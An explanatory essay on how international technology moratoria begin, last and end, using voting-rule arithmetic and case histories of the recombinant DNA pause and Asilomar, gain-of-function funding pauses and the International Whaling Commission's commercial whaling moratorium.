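# How long international technology moratoria last, and what makes them end, persist or harden

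## What a moratorium is and how its length is measured

A moratorium is a halt to an activity, presented as temporary when it begins. It may be only a public promise, or it may be legally binding on states. Governments have used moratoria to stop nuclear tests, whaling and mining, and scientists have used them to stop their own experiments. A ban is a prohibition with no end date, but a moratorium that nobody ends can last just as long.

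Five cases show how differently such restraints can turn out. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different organisms. That halt lasted about seven months. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that sets catch limits for whales, voted to stop commercial whaling, and its moratorium still stands. The states that jointly manage Antarctica first agreed to refrain from mining there, then prohibited it by treaty in 1991. Nuclear powers have halted test explosions more than once, and one halt collapsed. Many countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person, although nobody is known to have done it.

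Some writers, such as Simon Cleobury in a 2024 paper on arms control for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, use "moratorium" only for a state's voluntary suspension of a military activity, which binds the state politically but not legally and which it can revoke at any time. The moratoria on nuclear testing since the 1990s fit this definition, but the whaling moratorium does not, because it is a legal rule that no single member can revoke. A comparison across fields needs the wider sense, at least to find out whether legal force makes a halt last longer.

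### Sunset clauses, review clauses and the default outcome

Most laws stay in force until someone repeals them, but a rule with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires or allows the parties to reconsider the rule on a set date, but the rule stays in force unless they change it. The two clauses differ in their default outcome, which is what happens to the rule if the parties cannot agree.

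Suppose 30 states agree to stop using a new kind of fishing net because they fear it wrecks the seabed. Any later decision needs three quarters of the votes. If all 30 vote, a decision takes 23 votes, so any eight states can form a blocking minority. Five years later, 18 governments want to keep the halt and 12 want to end it.

If 18 governments support the halt and 12 oppose it when the date set in the agreement arrives, neither side has the 23 votes needed to renew or change it. Under a sunset clause, the halt then ends because it isn't renewed, while under a review clause it continues because it isn't changed. The two clauses give opposite results whenever between eight and 22 of the 30 governments support the halt.

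Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, distinguishes sunset clauses from duration clauses, which guarantee a treaty a minimum life but don't end it when that time is up. The 1936 Montreux Convention, which governs the Turkish Straits, was to remain in force for twenty years and is still in force after ninety. Kouroutakis also describes conditional sunset clauses, which end a rule when some event occurs. For example, one customs convention lapses if it has fewer than five parties for twelve months in a row. Such conditions make the end date uncertain and can lead to disputes over interpretation. In investment law, by contrast, "sunset clause" often means a provision that keeps a treaty's existing protections in force after a state has left. The Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause lasts twenty years.

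A measure with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless it is renewed. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, found that legislatures extend emergency laws past their sunset dates or make them permanent more often than not. Sixteen sections of the US Patriot Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress reauthorised the act several times after very limited evaluation. A paper on sunset legislation from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung suggests a reason. Time limits are meant to make supporters of a rule justify keeping it, but those supporters are often the agencies and interest groups with the most expertise and the strongest motive to organise. This evidence comes from national law, where a parliament can renew by simple majority. Renewal is harder when it requires the agreement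 of three quarters of a group of states, as in the fishing-net example.

### How treaties start to bind, and how states get out of them

Negotiators first have to adopt a text, either by consensus or by vote. Consensus means that no participant formally opposes the text, so any one of them can block it. A vote often requires a qualified majority, which is a threshold above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, gives two thirds of the states present and voting as the default when a conference has not agreed on a voting rule.

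States next sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing does not yet bind them to it, but according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signatory must in good faith refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force, usually after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states.

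The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how far apart these steps can be. Negotiations in Geneva required consensus but, as Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*, ended in August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote the next month. President Clinton signed for the United States two weeks later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty has still not taken effect because several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

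States can also escape a single rule without leaving the agreement. A reservation, which a state makes when it joins, excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. An objection, as the term is used in whaling, is a member's formal notice that it will not be bound by a newly adopted rule. (In general treaty law, the word usually means a protest against another state's reservation.) The Kyoto Protocol on climate change has a similar opt-out. If consensus fails, its parties can adopt a new annex by a three-quarters majority, and the annex then binds every party except those that notify their refusal within six months. Opt-outs make strict rules easier to adopt, but they leave out the states that the rules would constrain most.

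Withdrawal ends all of a state's obligations under a treaty, but the treaty stays in force for the other parties. Most treaties that allow withdrawal require a waiting period. A party to the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines must explain its reasons and wait six months, or longer if it is at war when the six months end. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state generally has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General concluded that it could not do so without the agreement of every other party.

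The general law of treaties favours survival. Most treaties run for an indefinite period, and a treaty does not normally end merely because its membership has fallen below the number required for it to enter into force. Drafters who want an agreement to end automatically have to say so in the text. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 was set to expire in June 2002, but its members extended it to 2003 and then to 2005.

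### Four fates, and a test for ossification

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett divides moratoria into those that are quickly lifted and those that become indefinite. Four outcomes describe the cases better:

- **Lifting:** those entitled to end the restraint do so deliberately, as the biologists did in 1975.
- **Breakdown:** a party resumes the activity, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it went back to nuclear testing.
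- **Hardening:** a temporary restraint becomes indefinite or gains legal force, as in Antarctica.
- **Still standing:** the restraint remains in force in much the form in which it began.

One activity can pass through several of these outcomes. The nuclear powers' first joint halt to testing broke down, and their present one has only partly hardened, because the resulting treaty is not yet in force. The whaling moratorium counts as still standing because its text has not changed, although after four decades without repeal it looks permanent.

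A long moratorium may be a sign of success or of paralysis. It persists if it survives while the reason for it still holds, and ossifies if it survives after its stated reason has gone because the rules or politics of changing it stand in the way. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes the domestic version of ossification, in which laws and agencies outlive their original function.

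A restraint has ossified, rather than merely persisted, if the stated reason for it has gone and the parties would not adopt it afresh today under the original voting threshold. If the reason has gone but they would still adopt it, they have found another reason, and the rule rests on present consent. If the danger remains but too few parties would vote for the rule today, procedure is keeping in force a rule that still serves its purpose. With 18 supporters, the thirty fishing states could neither adopt their halt afresh nor repeal it, so whether it has ossified depends on whether the net damages the seabed.

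The test is hardest to apply when the reason for a moratorium has changed. In 1982, the case for the whaling moratorium rested largely on depleted stocks and doubts about the science of catch limits. Many governments now object to killing whales at all. Where a whale population has recovered, this moral objection has replaced depletion as the reason to protect it. Opponents think the rule has outlived its purpose, while defenders think members have changed their minds about whaling. The second question could settle this disagreement, but nobody votes on whether to adopt a rule that already exists.

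Failed attempts at repeal are the nearest substitute for a new vote on a moratorium, but a poor one. At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, five governments backed a draft resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that it was withdrawn on the last day. This suggests that the sponsors lacked the votes they needed, but it doesn't show how many members would vote for the moratorium if it were proposed again.

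No measurement can show that a moral reason for a moratorium has expired. Researchers can count whales or test whether a cloning technique harms animals, but if the objection is that cloning offends human dignity, only a change of opinion can remove it. Stated reasons may also differ from real ones. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveyed technologies that states abandoned or never built and found the exact motives hard to establish. Cost, infighting and diplomatic haggling were mixed with genuine concern about risk. A halt can also cut off the evidence that would show whether it is still needed, because an activity nobody carries out produces little data about its dangers.

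### Why length is hard to measure

A moratorium's length can be measured from when someone announces it, when the parties adopt it or when it enters into force. Counted to December 2026, the Antarctic mining prohibition is 35 years old from signature but nearly 29 from entry into force. The whaling moratorium is 44 years old from the vote and about 40 from the first season it covered. The range is wider for nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, China in 1996 and North Korea in 2017. The present halt is thus 36, 34, 30 or nine years old, depending on whose tests count, and the treaty meant to make it binding has not entered into force. Hall dates France's moratorium from 1992, although France tested again in 1995 and 1996.

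The end date can be just as unclear. The biologists agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume under safeguards, but the US government did not issue its guidelines until June 1976. The halt lasted seven months if measured to the first date and almost two years if measured to the second.

| Activity | Start | Legal form | Written end or review date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
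| Recombinant DNA research | Public letter, July 1974 | Voluntary halt by scientists | No fixed end date; an international meeting planned for early 1975 | Lifted in 1975; graded safety rules took its place |
| Commercial whaling | Vote in July 1982; effect from the 1985–86 season | Binding rule under the whaling convention, open to objection | Review by 1990 | Still standing; three countries hunt commercially |
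| Mining in Antarctica | Voluntary restraint from 1977; protocol signed in October 1991, in force from January 1998 | Binding treaty protocol | No end date; any of the states with voting rights may request a review conference from 2048 | Hardened, and in force |
| Nuclear testing | First joint halt, November 1958; present national halts, 1990 to 1996 | Voluntary declarations; a partial ban in force since 1963; a full ban not in force | None for the present halts; the 1996 treaty has no end date and provides for a review ten years after entry into force | First halt broke down in 1961; present halt stands, under strain |
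| Human reproductive cloning | National measures from the 1990s; European protocol signed in January 1998, in force from March 2001; UN declaration, March 2005 | National laws; a binding regional protocol; a non-binding UN declaration | None in the protocol or the declaration; end dates in some national laws | Still standing, with no binding global treaty |

A moratorium can remain in force while the activity it covers continues. Three countries still hunt whales commercially despite the whaling moratorium (Kämmerer, 2026, *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*). The moratorium's duration therefore differs from the length of time without commercial whaling, which is zero. The large powers, by contrast, have stopped testing nuclear weapons without a comprehensive treaty in force.

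Even there, outsiders may not know how firm the halt is, because voluntary moratoria seldom come with inspections. Cleobury writes that a nuclear test would be obvious, but a state could secretly build up its capacity to test and plan to revoke its moratorium later. Governments also dispute whether tests have already taken place. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny, and that the United States and Russia each threatened to resume their own. A year later, Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to verify the test-ban treaty, voiced alarm at talk of a return to testing (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

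Restraints still in force distort any average length because their end dates are unknown. In the table, only the recombinant DNA halt and the first nuclear test halt, which lasted just under three years, have ended. Their mean length is less than two years, but that figure excludes the restraints that have lasted for decades, because they have not ended. Including those at their present age helps, but it treats each one as if it ended today. Statisticians instead record such a case as "at least forty years" and estimate the chance of an ending in each year, but this method needs far more than five cases.

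These five cases are also not a random sample. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control, while technologies that nobody built are barely remembered. Some of the most complete restraints may be missing from the record because the activity never became important enough for anyone to notice its absence.

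## Replacing a halt with graded rules: recombinant DNA research

Of the five restraints, only the halt on recombinant DNA research was ended by the people who had called for it. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes up the combined DNA copies it each time the cell divides and can also make the protein it encodes. Manufacturers produce human insulin this way.

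### The halt of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already stopped one of his own experiments. In 1971 his group was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

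In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter. In it they asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

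Berg's group asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, a much larger category of experiments, so the halt never applied to the whole field. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that the group disagreed about this work because it covered so many experiments of differing hazard.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on possible rather than demonstrated risk. They set no end date but called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists were to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition was fairly easy to meet because it required a serious assessment of the danger but no proof of safety.

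Nobody inspected laboratories, but the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Peterson mentions a supplier that helped enforce it by shipping enzymes with a notice forbidding their use in the experiments the letter listed. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council in effect banned those experiments. The council funded much of the country's molecular biology, so British researchers who ignored the ban could lose funding as well as their colleagues' approval.

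### Asilomar and the sorting of experiments

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Of the 153 participants, 133 were molecular biologists and the rest were journalists and lawyers. Peterson writes that some scientists resisted calling any experiment hazardous because they feared the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Others expected governments to ban the research if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested giving each type of experiment its own risk estimate, with safety rules to match. This gave participants an alternative to stopping all the research or allowing all of it.

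A law professor then explained that courts could hold scientists liable for harm from unsafe experiments, which strengthened support for required safety practices. The organisers were wary of holding votes they might lose, but one of them, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, forced a decision by calling for votes. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. Andrew Lewis, a government virus researcher, wanted more data before any of the work went ahead.

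*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the new system. A scientist first estimated how dangerous an experiment could be, mainly from the source of the DNA and its possible effects on the organism that received it. The estimate determined which of four containment levels the experiment needed, though a further group of experiments had to wait.

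| Estimated risk | Typical work | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Ordinary hygiene of a clinical laboratory |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Negative air pressure; weakened host organisms |
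| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Airlocks, showers and waste treatment; hosts tested for their inability to spread |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; large volumes of potentially harmful products | None available was thought adequate |

Physical containment relies on equipment and procedures, while biological containment, which Brenner promoted, relies on organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One could partly substitute for the other, so researchers who showed that a weakened strain died outside the laboratory might be allowed to work with fewer physical barriers. Berg and colleagues called each experiment's assigned containment level provisional and expected scientists to raise or lower it as evidence came in.

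The rule in the last row of the table kept part of the moratorium in effect. Peterson calls it a de facto ban in the short to medium term, because high-containment laboratories were scarce and expensive to build.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The Asilomar recommendations were only advice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had set up an advisory committee in October 1974, as the Berg letter requested. The committee spent 1975 turning the recommendations into detailed guidelines. Many scientists attacked its summer draft as too lax, 48 of them in a joint letter, and the committee tightened the text in December. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director since July 1975, insisted on a public hearing before issuing the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged that day.

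NIH assigned each type of permitted experiment a physical and a biological containment level. The physical levels ran from P1, standard good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers. The lowest biological level, EK1, required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required a version so weakened that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 added feeding tests on animals to confirm this low survival rate. NIH also listed experiments that nobody should perform yet.

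NIH could bind only those it funded. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the researchers they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily. The main sanction was the loss of grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised him through his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years.

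### Thirty months to change the rules

Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines, thought they needed revising within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regrets that the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. He also faults NIH for promising frequent revisions without setting out a procedure for making them. Opponents of the research therefore focused on due process, and the rules barely changed for two and a half years.

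The committee began revising the rules in January 1977, published a proposal that September and defended it at a hearing in December. NIH published a further revision in July 1978. The health secretary's chief lawyer held another hearing in September, and NIH staff reviewed 170 letters. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979.

A new law could have halted the research again during those two years. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate it in 1977 and 1978, and Johnson notes that the proposals included a total moratorium until the government had assessed the risks. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and several cities and states passed their own rules.

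The 1979 guidelines added a procedure for changing the rules. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an open meeting of the committee, and the director then decided. The rules could also be eliminated once they were no longer needed. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments using K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify a local safety committee instead of NIH. It lowered the requirements for other hosts that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

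In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter calling for the halt and helped organise Asilomar, proposed with his colleague Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to three to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH funds. It accepted a simpler version that required advance review of certain experiments.

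### The evidence for relaxing them

Much of the case for relaxing the rules rested on what researchers knew about K-12. In British trials published in 1975, volunteers swallowed the strain, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977, infection specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and judged it very unlikely that a piece of foreign DNA could turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. By October, a signatory of the Berg letter was citing their near-unanimous view to oppose a bill in Congress.

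NIH also paid for a direct test of the feared harm. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small amount should have been detectable. They put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for signs of infection. In 1979 they reported finding none in those mice. Some preparations of the DNA without the bacteria did infect mice, but much less readily than the virus itself. In March 1978 a judge had rejected an opponent's request to block the study.

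These results justified relaxing the rules for K-12 more than for anything else. After the committee voted in 1979 to exempt most K-12 work, one critic wrote to Fredrickson that the test results were far from clear-cut and that many of the questions raised at Falmouth remained open. Peterson reports no incident of material escaping from a laboratory during work under the guidelines. That is weaker evidence than the mouse tests, since an organism that escaped and did no harm might go unnoticed.

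LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, wrote in a December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had probably set the research back by two or three years at most. He gave no calculation, and as a three-term member of the committee he was judging a system he had helped to run. His estimate covers both the halt and the rules that followed. Since the halt lasted seven months and applied to only some experiments, any delay of two or three years must have come mostly from the rules.

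### Why the halt ended so quickly

The scientists who had called the halt could end it by broad agreement at one conference, without a treaty amendment or any government's consent. The later history of the guidelines suggests that this is why the halt ended quickly. The subject and many of the people were the same, and the evidence increasingly favoured relaxing the rules, but scientists could no longer change them on their own. Ending the voluntary halt took seven months, while the first revision of the government's rules took 30 months. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining that the guidelines were not being relaxed fast enough.

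The planned meeting gave the scientists a deadline for preparing a decision. Working groups arrived at Asilomar with draft rules, so participants had something to replace the halt with. The halt could still have continued, because the Berg letter had no sunset clause and its signatories could have asked for more time. But it is doubtful that other scientists would have complied, so a longer voluntary halt would more likely have broken down than become entrenched. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar, and that a colleague warned him that researchers waiting for the guidelines were close to mutiny.

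There was hardly any new evidence by February 1975, so it cannot explain the decision made that month. Berg and colleagues gave ignorance of the hazards as their reason for caution. Graded rules let research restart before anyone knew how dangerous it was, and evidence gathered afterwards helped to loosen the rules. But Fredrickson complains in his memoir that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out the actual risks.

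Commercial demand also explains the relaxation of the rules better than it explains the end of the halt. At the time of Asilomar, nobody had put the techniques to practical use. Stanford had nevertheless applied for a patent on them in November 1974, during the moratorium (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the Berg letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

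The historian Susan Wright attributes the relaxation of the rules more to politics than to evidence. She argues that the science remained uncertain throughout the period, so no particular policy followed from it. The K-12 results count against the strongest version of this view, because they were evidence against a specific fear about the host that most laboratories used. But NIH also lowered containment for other hosts, where this evidence was less relevant, and Wright's explanation is more persuasive for those cases.

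### A question narrow enough to answer

Critics of Asilomar say that the scientists asked how to do the research safely but not whether to do it. Baltimore told participants at the start that wider social issues and biological warfare were not on the agenda. The organisers, who also chose the guests, invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People, but when he could not come they turned down the younger member he suggested. Yi quotes one participant who later complained that the meeting did little or nothing about the effects of "big-business-driven biotechnology" on universities and society.

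Walters concedes that the guest list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but argues that these faults matter less than the fact that scientists spent 18 months examining a hazard before it had harmed anyone. Peterson adds the tactical defence that the leading researchers feared a dispute over the purposes of genetic engineering would derail the safety rules and leave the decision to Congress or to agencies whose restrictions would be hard to undo. Outsiders gained a say through the hearings of 1976 to 1978 and the enlarged committee, which partly answers the complaint about who wrote the safety rules. It is a weaker answer to those who wanted a debate about whether to go ahead, because the research had already resumed by then.

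The narrow agenda probably shortened the moratorium. Experiments can show whether a bacterium infects mice, but not whether people ought to redesign living things, a question that heritable genome editing also raises. If the signatories of the Berg letter had stopped work until society settled that question, a conference of biologists could not have declared it settled seven months later.

### Later pauses on risky virus research

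Influenza researchers tried a similar pause in 2012 and found it harder to end. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. In January about 40 researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause, and the researchers did not lift theirs until January 2013. Even then, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

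Like Berg and his colleagues, these researchers could lift their own pause, and they had set a firmer date for doing so. But when the 60 days ran out, they had no agreed rules to replace it and were waiting for governments to write some. Brenner's solution was also of limited use to them, because although a gene can be copied in a bacterium too weak to spread, learning what makes a virus spread often requires working with one that is able to.

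In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government imposed a pause itself. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The government lifted it in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review of the riskiest proposals before funding them. As at Asilomar, controls on individual experiments replaced a halt, but the change took more than three years.

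The restraint returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a disease-causing organism more dangerous. The suspension was to last at least until the government completed a new oversight policy. He gave officials 120 days to write it, and they missed the deadline in early September. Because the order tied the suspension to the policy's completion rather than to the deadline, their delay prolonged the pause.

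## The vote needed to lift a ban: commercial whaling

In 1975, biologists could end their own moratorium by agreeing at a single conference. Governments that want to end the moratorium on commercial whaling need three quarters of the votes cast in the International Whaling Commission, and they have never come close. They have also used the same voting rule to stop the anti-whaling majority from adding new protections.

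### The Schedule and paragraph 10(e)

The 1946 whaling convention was a treaty among whaling states. Its stated aim was to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". (A stock is a population of one species in one region that managers treat as a unit.) An attached Schedule sets the detailed rules, such as catch limits, seasons and closed areas. It binds the members, and the Commission can amend it. Amendments need three quarters of the votes cast, while non-binding resolutions need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count in either case.

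For decades the Commission set limits far too high. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024) puts the twentieth-century catch at about 2.9 million whales, with nearly 70,000 killed each year in the 1960s. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt. The Commission, which then had 14 members, refused because it preferred to regulate stock by stock. Governments opposed to whaling then joined in large numbers, and 37 members attended the 1982 meeting. They voted 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, one fewer than it received.

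The decision became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. As published in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, the paragraph sets catch limits at zero for the 1986 coastal season and the 1985/86 open-sea season "and thereafter". The Commission undertook to keep the provision under review, based on the best scientific advice, and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. The Commission did not specify which findings would justify a change.

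Paragraph 10(e) is therefore a review clause. The catch limits stayed at zero by default, even if the assessment was late or disputed. When members met in Muscat in 1998 and kept the zero limits, they only had to update the Schedule's tables. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) shows that they replaced one season's dates with the next.

Members could have given the moratorium an end date, as they had in 1979 when they closed the Indian Ocean to commercial whaling for ten years. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule* (1989) extended that ban to 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise", and in 1992 members made it indefinite. They might also have renewed a moratorium that had an end date. But renewing the Indian Ocean ban took three quarters of the votes, whereas keeping the moratorium takes only a little over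 a quarter.

### Three supporters for every opponent

Under a three-quarters rule, a proposal needs at least three votes in favour for each vote against. The table applies that threshold to eight votes, including two that needed only a simple majority.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Votes needed to change the Schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial catch limits | 25 | 7 | 24 | Passed |
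| 1994 | Southern Ocean sanctuary | 23 | 1 | 18 | Passed |
| 2006 | Declaration against the moratorium | 33 | 32 | 49 | Passed by simple majority; not binding |
| 2018 | Japan's package to resume whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 | Failed |
| 2018 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 48 | Failed |
| 2024 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 41 | Failed |
| 2024 | Resolution supporting the moratorium | 37 | 12 | 37 | Passed by simple majority; not binding |
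| 2026 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 18 | 43 | Failed |

The whaling side came closest in 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis. Members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a press release from a coalition of campaign groups, called it a historic sea-change. In law it changed nothing. To amend the Schedule, the same side would have needed 49 of those 65 votes, 16 more than it had. Its majority was also thinner than the declaration suggested. At that meeting members again defeated Japan's proposals to let its coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year and to abolish the Southern Ocean sanctuary, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recounts. (Minkes are the smallest of the large whales that commercial fleets still hunt, and the most numerous.)

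Japan tried again in 2018 in Florianópolis, Brazil. It proposed catch limits for abundant stocks and a new committee on sustainable whaling. It also wanted to change the convention so that a simple majority could amend the Schedule once a committee had agreed on the amendment by consensus. The package lost by 27 votes to 41, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, which meant that any 18 members could have blocked it.

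None of these votes shows the three-quarters rule blocking a majority that wanted to resume commercial whaling. But the rule probably limited what either side could achieve by recruiting new members. Both camps have recruited since the 1970s, and environmental groups regard a number of African and Caribbean members as representatives of Japan's interests, according to Correio do Brasil's *Fracassa proposta para criação de santuário de baleias no Atlântico Sul* (2026). The recruiting that produced 33 votes in 2006 led only to a declaration, but under a simple majority rule it could have ended the ban within a meeting or two.

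The rule has also blocked opponents of whaling, who want a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Brazil first proposed it in 1998, and supporters have sought approval since 2001. They have won large majorities, but never enough to pass it. In 2024 the proposal received 40 votes for and 14 against, one vote short. *Brasil tenta criar santuário de baleias há 28 anos* (Porto, 2026) reports that it failed again in 2026 in Hobart, Tasmania, with 39 votes for, 18 against, and Iceland and Türkiye abstaining.

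The 2026 proposal was further from passing than press accounts suggested when they described it as four votes short. Four more votes would have been enough only if four opponents had changed sides. If all 18 opponents had still voted against, supporters would have needed 54 votes, 15 more than they had. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) notes that Finland and Luxembourg, both supporters, were absent. If they had attended and voted in favour, the count would have been 41 to 18, but the threshold would have risen to 45 and the proposal would still have been four votes short.

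If members lifted the moratorium, the sanctuary would remain in place until three quarters of them voted to remove it too. Norway calls the sanctuary redundant because the moratorium already covers those waters, but that is true only while the moratorium stands. Both sides therefore have good reason to care about the sanctuary, even though nobody hunts there.

A minority can sometimes prevent a vote. In 2022 several members left the room before the vote on the sanctuary, so the meeting lacked a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. At the next meeting, in Lima in 2024, the acting chair grouped all the decisions into one session and ruled that attendance at the start would count for the whole session.

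Members have changed a default outcome once, for indigenous hunters. The moratorium does not cover subsistence whaling by communities in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean, which have their own catch limits. Those limits used to expire every few years, so hunters needed three quarters of the votes to continue whaling. In 2002 Japan and its allies blocked the limit for bowhead whales, and Alaskan hunters waited five months for a special meeting to restore it. Under a 2018 amendment, the limits renew automatically for six years if the hunters do not request an increase and the stocks have not changed. The first such renewal took place in 2024, without a vote.

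### What became of the scientific review

In 1982 the best argument for setting commercial catch limits at zero was that the existing rules did not work. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) says paragraph 10(e) was adopted because the earlier provisions of paragraph 10 had proved deficient as a framework for managing stocks. Those provisions depended on estimates of how many whales a stock could lose each year without shrinking, which scientists could not measure reliably.

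The Commission's Scientific Committee produced a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. It needs only the record of past catches and estimates of current numbers from surveys at sea. A formula turns these into a catch limit, which falls as the estimates become less certain. If a stock appears to be below 54% of its size before whaling, the limit is zero. Scientists tested the formula in simulations that followed whale populations for a hundred years, including some in which the catch records were wrong.

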